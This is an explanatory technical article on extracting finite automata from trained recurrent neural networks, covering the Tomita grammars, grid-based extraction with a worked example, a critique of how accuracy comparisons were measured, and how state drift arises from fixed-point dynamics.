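# Why rules extracted from neural networks can generalise better than the networks

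## How a finite automaton is extracted from a recurrent network

Rule extraction means constructing explicit, readable rules from a trained neural network. One branch deals with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the state, from step to step. In the early 1990s, several research groups trained small recurrent networks to decide which strings of 0s and 1s belong to a given formal language. They then used the trained networks to build finite automata, much simpler machines that move among a limited number of discrete states.

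*Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) gives four reasons for extracting rules from a network: to explain the network, to verify it before it is used where safety matters, to find its errors, and to get a good model of the data, using the network only as a tool. In early experiments, the extracted automaton unexpectedly often classified long unseen strings better than the network it came from.

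### Automata and regular languages

A formal language is a set of strings over an alphabet, here 0 and 1. A finite automaton has finitely many states, one of which is the start state, and each state is labelled accept or reject. For each state and symbol, a transition leads to exactly one next state. The automaton classifies a string by beginning in the start state and following one transition per symbol; the label of the final state is the classification. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts all of its strings and no others.

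To check that a string does not contain 000, someone reading it from left to right only needs to remember whether 000 has already appeared and, if not, whether none, one or two 0s came immediately before the current position. These four possibilities correspond to the four states of an automaton.

| State | Situation | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no 0 immediately before | B | A | accept |
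| B | one 0 immediately before | C | A | accept |
| C | two 0s immediately before | D | A | accept |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | reject |

The string 01001 takes the path A, B, A, B, C, A and ends in an accepting state. The string 1000 ends in D, as does every longer string that begins with it, because no transition leads out of D. Some languages are not regular. For example, no finite automaton accepts exactly the strings with as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit and a fixed number of states cannot record it.

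The 000 language is the fourth of seven languages that Tomita proposed in 1982, which became the standard test set for this research. The table follows the descriptions in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) and adds the number of states in the smallest automaton for each language, counting any rejecting state that the automaton cannot leave.

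| Tomita grammar | Accepted strings | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then of 1s, then of 0s, then of 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 |

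These machines are useful partly because they are tiny, so the experimenter knows the correct automaton and can compare an extracted one with it state by state. They differ widely in how many strings they accept. Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length, while grammar 5 accepts half the strings of each even length above zero.

### The network

The networks in the early experiments had a particular form, known as second-order. The state consists of $N$ units, each with a value between 0 and 1. There is one input unit per symbol, and each symbol of the string sets its own input unit to 1 and the rest to 0. The state then changes according to

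$$S_i(t+1) = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j(t)\, I_k(t)\Big)$$

Here $S_j(t)$ is the value of state unit $j$ at step $t$, $I_k(t)$ is the value of input unit $k$, and $W_{ijk}$ is a trainable weight. The function $g$ is the sigmoid, $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network is called second-order because each term in the sum multiplies a state value by an input value, whereas a first-order network adds separate contributions from the two.

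Only one input unit is on at a time, so the sum over $k$ reduces to a single term. In effect, the network has one weight matrix for the symbol 0 and another for the symbol 1. To read a symbol, it applies that symbol's matrix to the current state and then squeezes the result. An automaton's transition table likewise has one column per symbol. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues say this resemblance is why second-order networks learn state transitions easily. In their preliminary trials, first-order networks yielded the same automata but converged less often and more slowly.

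One state unit, $S_0$, is also the output. The network accepts a string if the value of $S_0$ after the last symbol is above 0.5, and rejects it otherwise. The training error for a string is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{target} - S_0)^2$, with a target of 1 for strings in the language and 0 for the others, and gradient descent changes the weights after each string. Because the error depends only on the output after the whole string, it doesn't specify automaton states or anything else the network should keep track of while reading.

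Giles and colleagues first trained the network on a small part of the data. Once it had learned that part or reached the limit on passes, they added ten strings it still misclassified and trained it again. They repeated this until the network classified the whole training set correctly or reached the limit on rounds. They also put an end symbol, with its own input unit, after every string, which gives the network one more step to set its final state.

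### The extraction algorithm

The state of a trained network of this kind can be any point in an $N$-dimensional cube, so there is no list of states to copy out. Extraction relies on the hypothesis that training groups state vectors with the same role, such as representing that the last two inputs were 0s, in one region of the cube, fairly well separated from the other groups. If so, each region can stand for an automaton state.

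Giles, Omlin and co-workers developed the most widely used method, which looks for such regions with a plain grid. Most later papers trace it to *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992).

1. Cut the range of each state unit into $q$ equal intervals. The number $q$ is the quantisation level. With $N$ units the cube falls into $q^N$ cells.
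2. Find the cell that contains the network's start vector. This cell becomes the start state of the automaton. Store the vector with it.
3. From the stored vector, run the network for one step on each symbol. If the resulting vector lands in a new cell, add that cell as a new automaton state and store the vector with it. If it lands in a cell that the search has already entered, draw a transition to that cell and discard the vector.
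4. Go on to the next cell, in the order of discovery (a breadth-first search), until every cell found has one outgoing transition for each symbol.
5. Label each cell accept or reject according to the output unit in its stored vector.
6. Minimise the resulting automaton, that is, merge the states that do the same job.

The search must end because there are finitely many cells, and it always yields a complete automaton with a single next state for each state and symbol. However, under the rule in step 3, the first vector to reach a cell represents the whole cell, so the automaton does not reflect what the network would have done from the other vectors in that cell. The order in which the search tries the symbols can determine which vector arrives first, so it can also change the resulting automaton.

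Jacobsson illustrates the search on a network with two state units and $q = 3$, which makes nine cells. The same setting is easy to follow with actual numbers. Call the output unit $u$ and the other unit $v$, leave out the end symbol, and suppose that the network has these weights, hand-picked for the 000 language:

- on reading 0, the new $u$ is $g(6u - 10v)$ and the new $v$ is $g(-0.5u + 6v)$;
- on reading 1, the new $u$ is $g(10u - 5v)$ and the new $v$ is $g(-10u + 5v)$.

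Let the start vector be (0.60, 0.00), and call the intervals low (below 1/3), middle, and high (above 2/3). The start vector lies in the cell middle–low. Reading 0 from there gives (0.97, 0.43), in the new cell high–middle. Reading 1 gives (1.00, 0.00), in the new cell high–low. The search moves to high–middle, where a 0 leads to (0.83, 0.89), in the new cell high–high, and a 1 leads back to high–low. From high–low, a 0 produces (1.00, 0.38). This differs from the earlier vector (0.97, 0.43) but falls in the same cell, so the search records the transition and discards the new vector. Two more cells complete the automaton.

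| Cell ($u$–$v$) | Stored vector | On 0 | On 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle–low (start) | (0.60, 0.00) | high–middle | high–low | accept |
| high–middle | (0.97, 0.43) | high–high | high–low | accept |
| high–low | (1.00, 0.00) | high–middle | high–low | accept |
| high–high | (0.83, 0.89) | low–high | high–low | accept |
| low–high | (0.02, 0.99) | low–high | low–high | reject |

The search has entered five of the nine cells. When $q$ is odd, the middle interval contains the accept threshold of 0.5. The start cell covers this interval, which here runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so a vector with $u = 0.4$ would belong to the same cell but be a rejecting one. The cell takes its label from the first vector to reach it, as does a similar cell in Jacobsson's drawing.

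This language needs only four states, so minimisation removes one of the five. It starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones, and splits a group whenever some symbol sends its members to different groups. On a 0, high–high goes to the rejecting state and the other accepting states do not, so high–high becomes its own group. High–middle then splits off because a 0 takes it to high–high. The start cell and high–low stay together because both accept, and both go to high–middle on 0 and high–low on 1. No continuation of the string can distinguish them, so they merge, which gives the four-state automaton A, B, C, D from the first table. Minimisation never changes which strings an automaton accepts, so any difference in behaviour between the automaton and the network must come from the earlier steps.

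A coarser grid would have produced the wrong automaton. With $q = 2$, the vectors (0.60, 0.00), (0.97, 0.43) and (1.00, 0.00) all fall in the cell where $u$ is above one half and $v$ is below it. Both symbols lead the search back to its first cell, so it stops with a single accepting state. The resulting automaton accepts every string, but the network rejects 000. The usual remedy is to start at $q = 2$ and raise $q$ until the extracted automaton labels every training string correctly.

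### Other ways to extract

A clear weakness of the grid is that its number of cells, $q^N$, grows exponentially with the number of units. With $q = 3$, eight units give 6,561 cells and a hundred units give about $5 \times 10^{47}$. In practice the search enters only a small fraction of the cells, but according to *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), the method does not scale to present-day networks, which have hundreds or thousands of hidden values compared with 8 in the original demonstration.

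Other methods find their regions differently. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, worked on the same kind of network at about the same time, but used intervals that they could split and merge during extraction. Wang and colleagues recorded the state vectors that occur while the network reads strings and grouped them with k-means, which sorts points around $k$ centres, with $k$ fixed in advance. For each cluster and symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition, because two vectors in one cluster can lead to different clusters on the same symbol. The grid search avoids this conflict by using only one vector from each region.

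Alquézar and Sanfeliu, whose work Jacobsson describes, assigned a separate state to each prefix of the training strings. They then merged the states whose vectors were closest together until another merger would have contradicted the data. Vahed and Omlin treated the network as a black box and ignored its state vectors. They collected the network's outputs for all strings up to a certain length and passed them to a general algorithm for learning automata.

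### Accuracy and fidelity

An extracted automaton is judged by its accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of strings on which a model, whether automaton or network, agrees with the true language. Fidelity is the share of strings on which the automaton agrees with the network it came from.

The two are linked. On any string where automaton and network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a gap between their accuracies can only come from strings on which they disagree. On one and the same set of strings, then,

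$$|\text{accuracy of automaton} - \text{accuracy of network}| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

If a network is right on 90% of the strings and its automaton on all of them, fidelity is exactly 90%. An automaton that is more accurate than its network is therefore not a fully faithful copy of it. Jacobsson recommends accuracy as the measure when the goal is to model the data, and fidelity when the goal is to analyse the network. He found no study up to 2006 that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most studies used networks that were nearly perfect at their task, and for such networks the two measures are almost equal.

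Both numbers depend on which strings are tested, including how long they are. Of the 32,768 strings of length 15, Tomita's grammar 1 accepts one, so a machine that rejects everything would score above 99.99% on the full set. In these experiments, test strings are out of distribution (unlike the training data) mostly because they are longer. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained on strings of 3 to 15 symbols and tested on strings of 200. There are about $10^{60}$ strings of that length, so they drew a random sample of 100,000 for each grammar, with accepted and rejected strings in their natural proportions.

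## What the comparisons measured

By definition, a correct automaton classifies strings of every length correctly. If extraction recovers the target language's automaton exactly, the gap in accuracy between the automaton and the network is the network's error rate, and testing the automaton on more strings provides no further information. The experiments can show how often extraction recovers the correct automaton, and whether an automaton with mistakes still does better than its network.

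### A ten-state automaton that nobody had looked at

Giles and colleagues ran a clean early test in 1991. A program generated a random regular language whose smallest automaton has ten states, and the researchers trained their networks without looking at it. They used the first 1,000 binary strings, ordered by length and then alphabetically, which include every string of up to eight symbols and nearly all of those with nine.

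Giles and colleagues trained four second-order networks from random starting weights, two with six state units and two with ten. Both ten-unit networks and one of the six-unit networks learned the training set within 1,000 passes. They extracted automata from these three networks at several quantisation levels. The same ten-state automaton appeared at $q = 2$ in one of the ten-unit networks and at $q = 2$, 3 and 4 in the six-unit network. The automata from the other levels all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. They chose the recurring automaton as their guess before getting the true one from the program, and the two matched exactly.

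The networks were also tested on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, and were usually wrong on less than 1% of them. More than 98% of these strings have at least ten symbols, so the test mostly measures generalisation to strings longer than those in training, though the longest are less than twice as long.

The gap here was small, at under one percentage point. Arguably, it is more impressive that the procedure found an unknown ten-state machine from 1,000 labelled strings. Giles and colleagues report that, for most of the networks they trained, the chosen automaton classified unseen strings better than the network did. They attribute this to the network's errors accumulating over long strings.

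An extracted automaton can't generalise better than a network that makes no errors. The same paper mentions networks that made no mistakes on any string tested, and Watrous and Kuhn reported second-order networks that correctly recognise strings of arbitrary length, given enough training examples, though no finite test can establish this. Jacobsson, summarising the 1992 experiments of Giles and colleagues, accordingly writes that the extracted machines "sometimes" generalised better.

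### Less training data, a wider gap

A 1996 study by Omlin and Giles found much larger gaps. It is one of several studies that Jacobsson cites as evidence that extracted machines can be more accurate than their networks. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks for each of five training-set sizes. They discarded every extracted automaton that mislabelled a training string and compared the networks with the smallest automaton that remained, although larger ones also fitted the data. The table shows error rates on strings of length 1,000 for three of the five sizes.

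| Training strings | Network error | Error of the smallest consistent automaton | Gap in percentage points | Automaton errors per 100 network errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.57 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 13.50 | 48 |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 18.54 | 69 |

As the training set shrinks, the gap in percentage points between the network's error and the automaton's grows, but the automaton removes a smaller proportion of the network's errors. With 1,000 training strings, it removes almost all of them. The mean error of the 25 automata at that size is 0.02%, which could come from 24 perfect automata and one that is wrong on 0.5% of the strings. With 300 strings the automaton removes about half of the errors, and with 50 it removes less than a third. At the smaller sizes, most of the advantage can't come from having found the correct automaton, because a typical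 automaton was itself badly wrong.

In the last row, the networks trained on 50 strings were wrong on 60.24% of the test strings, which is worse than giving the same answer every time could have been. Accepting every string is wrong only on strings outside the target language, and rejecting every string is wrong only on strings in it, so for any language one of the two is wrong on at most 50% of the test set. Reversing all the networks' answers would have cut their error to 39.76%, slightly below the automaton's.

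The automaton's 41.70% error beats a constant guess only if accepted strings make up between 41.7% and 58.3% of the test set. Outside that range, always guessing the more common class would have done better than both the network and the automaton. The automaton has a lower error than the network in this row, but it is hard to call that successful generalisation. The row for 300 strings is more convincing, since 12.39% is a low error for any reasonably balanced test, and the row for 1,000 strings is more convincing still.

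### Other languages and another measure

Work by Alquézar and co-workers gives some reason to think these results aren't peculiar to a few languages or to one way of extracting automata. According to Jacobsson, in 1997 they applied their state-merging method to a wide variety of regular languages (at least 15) and two types of network, and the extracted machines did significantly better on average than the networks.

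Jacobsson gives no figures for this study, so it broadens the evidence but can't be used to measure the gap. An average can also hide languages on which the network did better. These automata had three possible labels (accept, reject and unknown), so how they compare with a network that must always accept or reject depends on how one scores "unknown".

In *Inferring stochastic regular grammars with recurrent neural networks* (1996), Carrasco, Forcada and Santamaría studied a harder version of the problem, in which the network saw only strings from a random source and no examples of rejected strings. They tested how well the network learned the source's probabilities. An automaton extracted from the network, with newly estimated transition probabilities, came closer to the true distribution than the network did. But re-estimating the probabilities fits the automaton to the data a second time,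 so extraction alone doesn't account for the improvement.

### Correct automata from half-trained networks

Wang and colleagues returned to the seven Tomita grammars in 2018 with longer test strings. They stopped training at various points, and each time they tested the network on held-out strings of 3 to 15 symbols and on strings of 200 symbols, and extracted an automaton from it.

On grammar 3, the automaton was correct after 10 epochs and stayed at 1.0 throughout. At 10 epochs, the network scored 0.99 on short strings and 0.09 on strings of length 200. Its score on the long strings rose to 1.0 at epoch 50, then fell to 0.96 and 0.86 with more training, while its score on short strings stayed perfect. Too little training therefore does not fully explain the network's errors on long strings.

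On grammar 5, by contrast, the network learned almost nothing for the first 750 epochs, and extraction produced no correct automaton. Between epochs 750 and 800 the network reached perfect accuracy on both short and long strings, and from then on the extracted automaton was correct too. Wang and colleagues suggest that grammar 5 is difficult because accepted and rejected strings are so close to each other. Changing any single symbol of an accepted string gives a rejected one, since it changes whether the numbers of 0s and 1s are even. Until training moved the network out of a poor solution, its states did not form the groups that extraction needs.

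The table shows all seven grammars. The second column gives the number or share of strings of length 200 that each grammar accepts. The third gives the network's performance on short strings at the first checkpoint with a correct automaton, and the last two compare the scores at length 200 at the final checkpoint.

| Tomita grammar | Accepted at length 200 | Network on short strings when the automaton first became correct | Final network score | Final automaton score |
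|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 string | 0.98 (epoch 90) | 0.0044 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 string | 0.91 (epoch 300) | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 3 | about 2 in 100 billion | 0.99 (epoch 10) | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 4 | about 6 in 100 million | 1.0 (epoch 40) | 0.0078 | 1.0 |
| 5 | half | 1.0 (epoch 800) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | a third | 1.0 (epoch 210) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | about 1.3 million strings | 0.99 (epoch 60) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

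The paper's appendix labels the two network rows for grammars 1, 2, 6 and 7 only "train" and "test", which presumably correspond to short and long strings.

On grammars 1, 2, 3 and 7, extraction gave a correct automaton before the network was perfect even on short strings. The network for grammar 2 never became perfect and was still at 0.97 after 700 epochs. Giles and colleagues had already followed extraction during training in 1991, with a four-unit network learning grammar 4. The extracted automaton started small and grew, then shrank to the correct four states and stayed there at every quantisation level they tried. Evidently the automaton can reach its final form while the network's weights are still changing.

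An automaton extracted from a half-trained network can also generalise worse than the network. After 20 and 40 epochs on grammar 7, the network scored 0.64 and 0.94 on long strings, while its automaton scored only 0.002 both times. By epoch 60 both scored 1.0. The automaton did not outscore the network at any checkpoint on this grammar.

The final scores show a gap on four grammars and none on the other three. Grammars 5 and 6, the only two with a reasonable balance of accepted and rejected strings at length 200, are among the three with no gap. This evidence is thin, because the table covers only seven training checkpoints for each grammar. Still, it is a reason to check what the scores measure and how rare accepted strings affect them.

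### What the scores in the table are

The heading over these scores in the published paper is "classification errors", but Wang and colleagues describe an automaton with a score of 1.0 as correct, so higher scores must be better. Several of the values make it unlikely that the scores are accuracies, although the text of the paper treats them that way.

On grammar 1, for instance, the network scored 0.0 after 30 and 60 epochs. As an accuracy, this would mean that it misclassified every string, which it could do only if it had learned the grammar very well. The scores of the early automata for grammars 5 and 6 are just as odd. They were 0.67 and 0.5 respectively at four consecutive checkpoints. These scores don't match those of an automaton that accepts every string, which at length 200 would be right on half the strings for grammar 5 and a third for grammar 6, or those of one that rejects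 every string, which would be right on half and two thirds.

The values fit a different measure, the F1 score, which people often use when one class is rare. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of accepted strings that the machine correctly accepts, $FP$ the number that it wrongly accepts, and $FN$ the number that it wrongly rejects. Correct rejections don't count at all. If a share $p$ of the strings belongs to the language, a machine that accepts everything gets $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.67 for $p = 1/2$ and 0.5 for $p = 1/3$, exactly the scores of the early automata. A machine that rejects everything gets 0, like the early networks.

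On this reading, some of the automaton's early leads don't show that it had learned more than the network. After 90 epochs on grammar 6, the automaton scored 0.5 and the network 0.0. The automaton was probably accepting every string and the network rejecting every string, so neither had learned the language. By accuracy, the network would be ahead, with two thirds of the strings right against the automaton's one third. The automaton's early lead on grammar 5, with 0.67 against network scores between 0.3 and 0.63, has the same weakness.

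The choice of measure also changes the size of the gap on grammar 4, where the network's final score was 0.0078. As an accuracy, this would mean the network was wrong on more than 99% of the long strings, but as an F1 score it could correspond to a much lower error rate. If the sample of 100,000 strings contained one grammatical string and the network accepted it, a score of 0.0078 would correspond to about 250 wrongly accepted strings, an error rate of 0.25%. If there were 60 grammatical strings and the network accepted all of them, the same score would correspond to about 15,000 wrongly accepted strings, an error rate of 15%.

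Wang and colleagues describe their sample as containing accepted and rejected strings in their natural proportions. A sample of this size would then almost certainly contain no accepted string of grammar 4, so no machine could have an F1 score above 0. Either the sample included extra accepted strings or the reported scores are not F1 scores.

Despite all this, the final comparison still shows that the automata did better than the networks on grammars 1 to 4. For both accuracy and F1, a score of 1.0 means no mistakes on the sample and a lower score means at least one, so the networks made mistakes on long strings and the automata made none. It is much less clear how many mistakes the networks made, and their tiny scores on grammars 1, 2 and 4 shouldn't be read as near-total failure.

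### Long random strings are almost all rejected

Switching to accuracy would not solve the problem of rare accepted strings, as one can see by counting those of grammar 4. Let $a(n)$ be the number of strings of length $n$ that avoid 000. For $n \geq 3$, each such string ends in 1, 10 or 100, and the part before this ending can be any shorter string that avoids 000. Therefore

$$a(n) = a(n-1) + a(n-2) + a(n-3)$$

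with $a(0) = 1$, $a(1) = 2$ and $a(2) = 4$. The sequence continues 7, 13, 24, 44 and so on. Each additional symbol eventually multiplies the count by about 1.839, while the total number of strings doubles. The share of accepted strings thus shrinks by a factor of about 0.92 per symbol and is close to $1.137 \times 0.9196^n$. At $n = 200$ this gives $6 \times 10^{-8}$, or 6 in 100 million.

An automaton whose only state is a rejecting one would therefore classify 99.999994% of random strings of length 200 correctly, even though it rejects every string and has learned nothing about runs of 0s.

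A less extreme mistake shows the same effect. An automaton that should reject every string containing 000 might reject only those containing 0000. It would then be wrong on exactly the strings that contain 000 but not 0000.

| String length | Strings that avoid 000 | Accuracy of an automaton that rejects everything | Error of an automaton that rejects only 0000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.4% | 67.6% | 30.4% |
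| 20 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 30.9% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 0.026% | 99.97% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.000006% | 99.999994% | 0.07% |

The second automaton follows the wrong rule at every string length. Its error still falls from about 30% to less than 0.1% as the strings get longer, because nearly every long random string contains 0000, and both the right rule and the wrong one reject such strings.

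This matters for the paper's otherwise most interesting comparison, in which Wang and colleagues deliberately studied incorrect automata. They trained networks with nine state units on grammars 3 and 4 until the networks were perfect on the short held-out strings. The automata they extracted were less accurate, at 93% for grammar 3 and 98% for grammar 4. They then drew 100,000 strings at each of several lengths between 20 and 200, again in roughly natural proportions. As the strings grew longer, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer, and the automata became more accurate than the networks.

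Wang and colleagues point to the growing share of rejected strings as an explanation for the automata's improvement. The automata's languages overlap heavily with the true ones, and the correct automaton also rejects most of the strings that an extracted one rejects. The calculation above suggests that this is enough to explain the improvement, which needn't mean that the automata handle long strings especially well.

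The rarity of strings that should be accepted doesn't explain the networks' decline, since they were tested on the same mix of strings as the automata and would have been nearly perfect if they had rejected everything. At length 200 there was hardly anything to reject wrongly, so nearly all of their errors must have been wrong acceptances. On grammar 4, this means the network accepted strings containing 000, which it had not done on short strings. The comparison shows that the automata avoided this real failure to generalise, but a machine that rejects everything would have avoided it as well.

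A more demanding test would use equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings at each length. Long accepted strings are too rare to find by random sampling, but one can build them directly from the counts. For a string of length $n$ in grammar 4, one chooses the ending 1, 10 or 100 with probabilities proportional to $a(n-1)$, $a(n-2)$ and $a(n-3)$, which for long strings are about 54%, 30% and 16%, then repeats this for the part that remains until the string is complete. Every accepted string of that length then has the same chance of appearing. Rejecting everything would score 50% on this test, and an automaton would have to recognise long accepted strings to do better.

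The choice of strings that should be rejected also matters. A random string of length 200 usually contains many runs of three or more 0s, so a machine that misses one run can still reject the string when it detects another. Strings with exactly one such run would test whether the machine detects a single violation and retains that information to the end of the string.

### Which automata entered the comparison

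Extraction gives several automata per network, one for each quantisation level or number of clusters, so researchers have to choose among them. In the 1991 experiment, they chose the small machine that recurred across networks and levels; most of the alternatives were huge. In 1996, they chose the smallest automaton that agreed with the training data. Both selection methods were proper because neither used the test strings, but the comparisons measured the combined effect of extraction and selection. An automaton taken at random from the same networks could have done much worse.

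For each grammar, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting states. They extracted an automaton from each network with every number of clusters from 3 to 15, which gave 130 automata per grammar. They counted an automaton as correct if it made no mistakes on the short held-out strings. All 130 were correct for grammar 1, but only half were for grammar 3, and the average over the seven grammars was 75%.

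Most of the poor results came from extractions with fewer than eight clusters. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because grammar 3 needs five states and an extraction with three or four clusters cannot produce that many. Once the number of clusters was large enough, the random starting state made little difference. This is an advantage of the method, since a user could simply choose a large number. It also means that the success rate depends on the range of settings the experimenters happened to try.

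An automaton could also count as "correct" here if it classified long strings perfectly but got some very short ones wrong. Wang and colleagues' training set happened to contain no strings shorter than three symbols, so the automata rejected very short strings that the true languages accept, and needed extra states to do so. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, the extracted automata had 6, 5 and 7 states, against 5, 4 and 5 in the true ones.

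The networks were also selected to some extent. In 1991 one of the four networks did not learn the training set in time, and only the other three were used for extraction. Wang and colleagues made sure that the nine-unit networks were perfect on short strings before comparing them with the automata extracted from them. The results also depended on network size. With five state units on grammar 3, every extraction failed, whereas networks with more than twenty units gave the correct automaton for most numbers of clusters. Choosing carefully among the candidate automata cannot make up for a poor enough network.

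Finally, every target language in the comparisons between automata and networks was regular, so a perfect automaton always existed. When extraction found it, the automaton was correct on strings of any length, including lengths at which nobody had tested the network. No perfect automaton exists for a non-regular language, so any automaton extracted from a network trained on one must misclassify some strings, and it could be less accurate than the network on longer strings.

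## Errors that build up in a continuous state

Giles and colleagues suspected that a build-up of errors caused the gap, but they did not measure it. Their explanation nevertheless became the most common one, and it is based on a real difference between an automaton and a network.

An automaton starts every step from an exact state. The automaton for the 000 language is in state A after reading either 1 or 01, and state A is the same whichever string led to it. A recurrent network usually reaches slightly different vectors after the two strings, and the difference carries over into the next step. The difference may then shrink, or grow until the network answers correctly after one string and wrongly after the other. State drift is the gradual movement of the network's state away from the region that represents the correct automaton state.

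### How a deviation shrinks or grows

The simplest case is a network with one state unit $x$ that reads the same symbol over and over. Each step applies the same update,

$$x(t+1) = F(x(t)), \qquad F(x) = g(k(x - 0.5) + b)$$

where $g$ is the sigmoid, the gain $k$ sets how steeply the new state depends on the old one, and $b$ is a constant offset. If the state is off by a small amount $\delta$, then one step later it is off by about $F'(x)\,\delta$. For the sigmoid, this factor is

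$$F'(x) = k\,y(1-y), \qquad y = F(x)$$

so it depends only on the gain and on where the new state $y$ lies. Over $n$ steps the factors multiply:

$$\delta_n \approx \delta_0 \cdot F'(x_0)\,F'(x_1)\cdots F'(x_{n-1})$$

Multiplying a deviation by 0.5 at each step reduces it to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps, while multiplying it by 1.2 makes it about six times as large. The growth has to stop eventually because the state can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but by then the state may be in the wrong region.

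The product $y(1-y)$ peaks at 1/4 when $y = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $y$ nears 0 or 1. Multiplying it by a gain of 6 gives a factor of 1.5 at $y = 0.5$ but 0.06 at $y = 0.99$. A unit therefore amplifies deviations when its value is near the middle of the range and almost erases them when it is close to 0 or 1.

With several units, a matrix of derivatives replaces the single factor. A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself. Small deviations from it die out if all the matrix's eigenvalues there are below 1 in absolute value, and they grow in some direction if any is above 1 in absolute value. Each input symbol has its own update, so a deviation that grows while the network reads 0s may vanish when it reads a 1.

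### A unit that forgets and a unit that remembers

Suppose that the alphabet contains only the symbol 0 and that the network must accept every string. The correct automaton has a single accepting state with a loop on 0. Let the network be one unit with a gain of 3 and an offset of −0.2:

$$x(t+1) = g(3(x(t) - 0.5) - 0.2), \qquad x(0) = 0.92$$

It accepts when its state is above 0.5.

| Number of 0s read | State | Answer |
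|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 | accept |
| 1 | 0.743 | accept |
| 2 | 0.629 | accept |
| 3 | 0.547 | accept |
| 4 | 0.485 | reject |
| 5 | 0.439 | reject |

The unit is right on strings of up to three symbols and wrong on all longer ones. Its state keeps falling towards 0.329, the only fixed point.

Grid extraction with $q = 2$ nevertheless gives the correct automaton. The start state, 0.92, lies in the upper cell. One step takes the unit to 0.743, which is in the same cell, so the search adds a loop and discards the new value. There are no other symbols to try, so the finished automaton has one accepting state with a loop. The search never runs the unit from 0.743, so the drift that makes the network's answers wrong does not affect the automaton. With a fine enough grid, the search would have followed the state into the rejecting half.

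The unit fails because the only state it can hold, 0.329, is a rejecting one, and it ends up there wherever it starts. With a gain of 3 the factor can't exceed 0.75, so no deviation grows, and any two states move closer together at every step. A unit that started at 0.10 would also end at 0.329. The steps get shorter too (0.177, 0.114, 0.082, 0.062), but they all go in the same direction, and four of them are enough to cross the threshold.

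A higher gain changes this. With a gain of 6 and the same offset, the unit has three fixed points.

| Fixed point | Factor for small deviations | Effect on nearby states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.901 | 0.54 | attracts |
| 0.603 | 1.44 | repels |
| 0.053 | 0.30 | attracts |

The state now goes from 0.92 to 0.911, 0.906 and 0.903 and settles at 0.901, so the unit accepts strings of every length. It can also hold a second value indefinitely, because any state below 0.603 settles at 0.053. The sigmoid pulls the state back towards one of these two values at each step, so the unit behaves much like a machine with two discrete states.

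A unit can have two stable fixed points only if an unstable one lies between them, so the factor has to exceed 1 somewhere. Since the factor is never more than $k/4$, the gain must be above 4. The offset raises the requirement in this example to about 5.2. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tino, Horne and colleagues (1995) work out a similar condition for two units that excite themselves and inhibit each other. If each unit's weight $w$ on its own previous value is above 4, stable fixed points can occur only where each unit is at least

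$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - 4/w}$$

away from 0.5. For a weight of 6 this means below 0.21 or above 0.79. Stable states thus sit towards the corners of the state space, and they move closer to the corners as the weights grow.

The high-gain unit also has a weakness, because its accept threshold (0.5) lies below the boundary between its two stable states (0.603). Suppose an earlier part of a string had left it at 0.593. Reading more 0s takes it through 0.589, 0.582, 0.573, 0.559, 0.538 and 0.507, and it accepts each time. The seventh 0 takes it to 0.460, and it rejects from then on. A test with up to six more symbols would miss this fault. Here the deviation from 0.603 grows, at first by a factor of about 1.4 per step.

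### States that last only a few symbols

Tino and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained networks. Their machines produce an output symbol after every input symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a whole string. One has four states, A to D. The input $b$ moves the machine to the next state until it reaches D, where it stays. The input $a$ leaves the state unchanged and makes the machine output the state's number, from 1 to 4. To imitate this machine, a network must remember the state through any number of $a$'s.

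They trained a network with two state units on strings with at most five $a$'s in a row. It reproduced the training set perfectly, but its update for $a$ had only two stable fixed points, which represented A and D, so nothing held the state at B or C. The vectors it reached after $b$ and after $bb$ lay near the border between the regions that the two fixed points attract. States near this border move slowly at first, like the 0.593 in the one-unit example, so the outputs stayed correct for eight $a$'s after $b$ and ten after $bb$. With more $a$'s, the state drifted from B to D and from C to A.

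This network began training with one fixed point, gained a second stable one in epoch 59, and had three stable ones from epoch 138 to epoch 321. Then a growing inhibitory weight between the units removed one of them. More training can therefore destroy a stable state without any visible effect on short strings. This may be why Wang and colleagues' network for grammar 3 got worse on long strings with more training, though they did not examine its fixed points.

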